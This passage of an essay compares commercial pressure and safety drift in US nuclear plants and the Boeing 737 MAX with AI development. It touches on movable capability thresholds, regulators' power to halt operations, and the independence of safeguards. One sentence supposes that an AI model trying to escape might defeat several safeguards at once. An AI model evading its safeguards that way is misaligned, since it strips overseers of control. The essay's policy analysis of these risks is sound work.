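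*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift. The simulation shows that the account is coherent, but not how often real organisations behave this way. Rasmussen relied heavily on accident investigations, which leave out companies that noticed the drift and corrected it. The reactors Hausman studied are a counterexample, since they came under strong pressure to earn money without any measured decline in safety.

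### The Boeing 737 MAX

The inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a deadline can affect safety decisions. Boeing launched the plane under intense pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), managers put countdown clocks in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records.

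Boeing left out synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates a plane's speed from other measurements and can help expose a faulty sensor. The committee attributes this to Boeing's focus on costs and the production schedule. It says such technology may have improved safety, but does not say it would have prevented the crashes.

Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without flight simulator training, which made the plane easier to sell. The committee found that Boeing therefore avoided design changes that might have led regulators to require simulator training. In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of such a requirement: "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

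Boeing already had reason to think pilots might need more training. The MAX's new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, airlines or pilots about the test, and argued the rules did not require it to.

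In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, warned a senior manager that exhausted workers and production pressure were endangering quality. Pierson testified that when he said the military would have stopped production, the manager replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production. In both 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor caused the flight-control software MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly.

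The committee blames commercial pressure, but also mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react and poor supervision by the FAA. An inquiry into a disaster cannot show how often similar deadlines cause no harm.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Amodei once told Congress that near-future AI models would be "similar to cars or airplanes", useful but potentially lethal. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares call this comparison disingenuous, given Amodei's own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. The table compares the industries on four points that affect how much we can learn about AI from their experience.

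| | Is the limit known? | Are accidents frequent enough to learn from? | Does the operator bear the loss? | Can a regulator stop operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Largely, from physics and risk analysis | Malfunctions are, meltdowns are not | Shutdowns yes, a catastrophe only in part | Yes |
| US airlines | Largely, from past accidents | Yes | In part | Yes |
| AI near the critical threshold | No | Minor incidents may be, loss of control is not | Lost sales yes, a catastrophe only in part | Not under the White House accord |

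Rasmussen's preferred remedy depends on people knowing where the boundary is. Fermi could calculate how far to pull out the control rod, and engineers can list the conditions a reactor needs to run safely. AI developers have no such list for the critical threshold. Companies try to draw visible boundaries by setting capability thresholds, but they can move these thresholds under the same pressures that cause drift.

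Learning from experience is also harder in AI. American airlines had about three accidents and 87 reported incidents per million departures in the early 1980s, and Rose still needed three decades of data to detect an effect. Nobody could find a similar effect among a few AI companies with a few serious incidents each. Rasmussen says that industries whose accidents are very rare and very large have to rely on predictions instead, and check during normal operation that each safeguard works. AI developers can test individual safeguards this way, but the predictions are reliable only if the safeguards fail independently, and a model trying to escape might defeat several at once.

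Hausman had to assume that the risk of disaster is higher where small malfunctions are more common. That assumption is riskier for AI, because everyday failures could become rarer while the danger of losing control grew.

Even in the nuclear industry, operators do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the liability cover that US law required of nuclear plants at about $660 million, which would pay for 3.3 percent of the damage if an accident did $20 billion of harm to others. Hausman concludes that the owners' own incentives are therefore inadequate. She also warns that her results may not apply to a plant about to close, which has little future profit to protect. An AI developer that expects to drop out of the race is in a similar position. Even the prospect of a large loss may not deter a company. Boeing put the cost of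 the MAX crashes at $19 billion, according to a newspaper report that the committee cites.

Hausman's explanation for the reactors also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep running a reactor damaged by poor maintenance, avoiding the costly shutdown that makes safety profitable. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) adds that reactors had fewer reportable safety events if their operating licences had taken longer to review. This is a correlation, but it held after controlling for many other differences between plants. The White House accord gives no one comparable power over AI models.

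A regulator's power to stop operations may not be enough either. The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, but did so only three days after the second, when China, the European Union and Canada had already grounded it. The FAA also let Boeing employees approve parts of the plane on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of these employees said they had experienced "undue influence". Karpf fears similar pressure on the evaluators inside AI companies.
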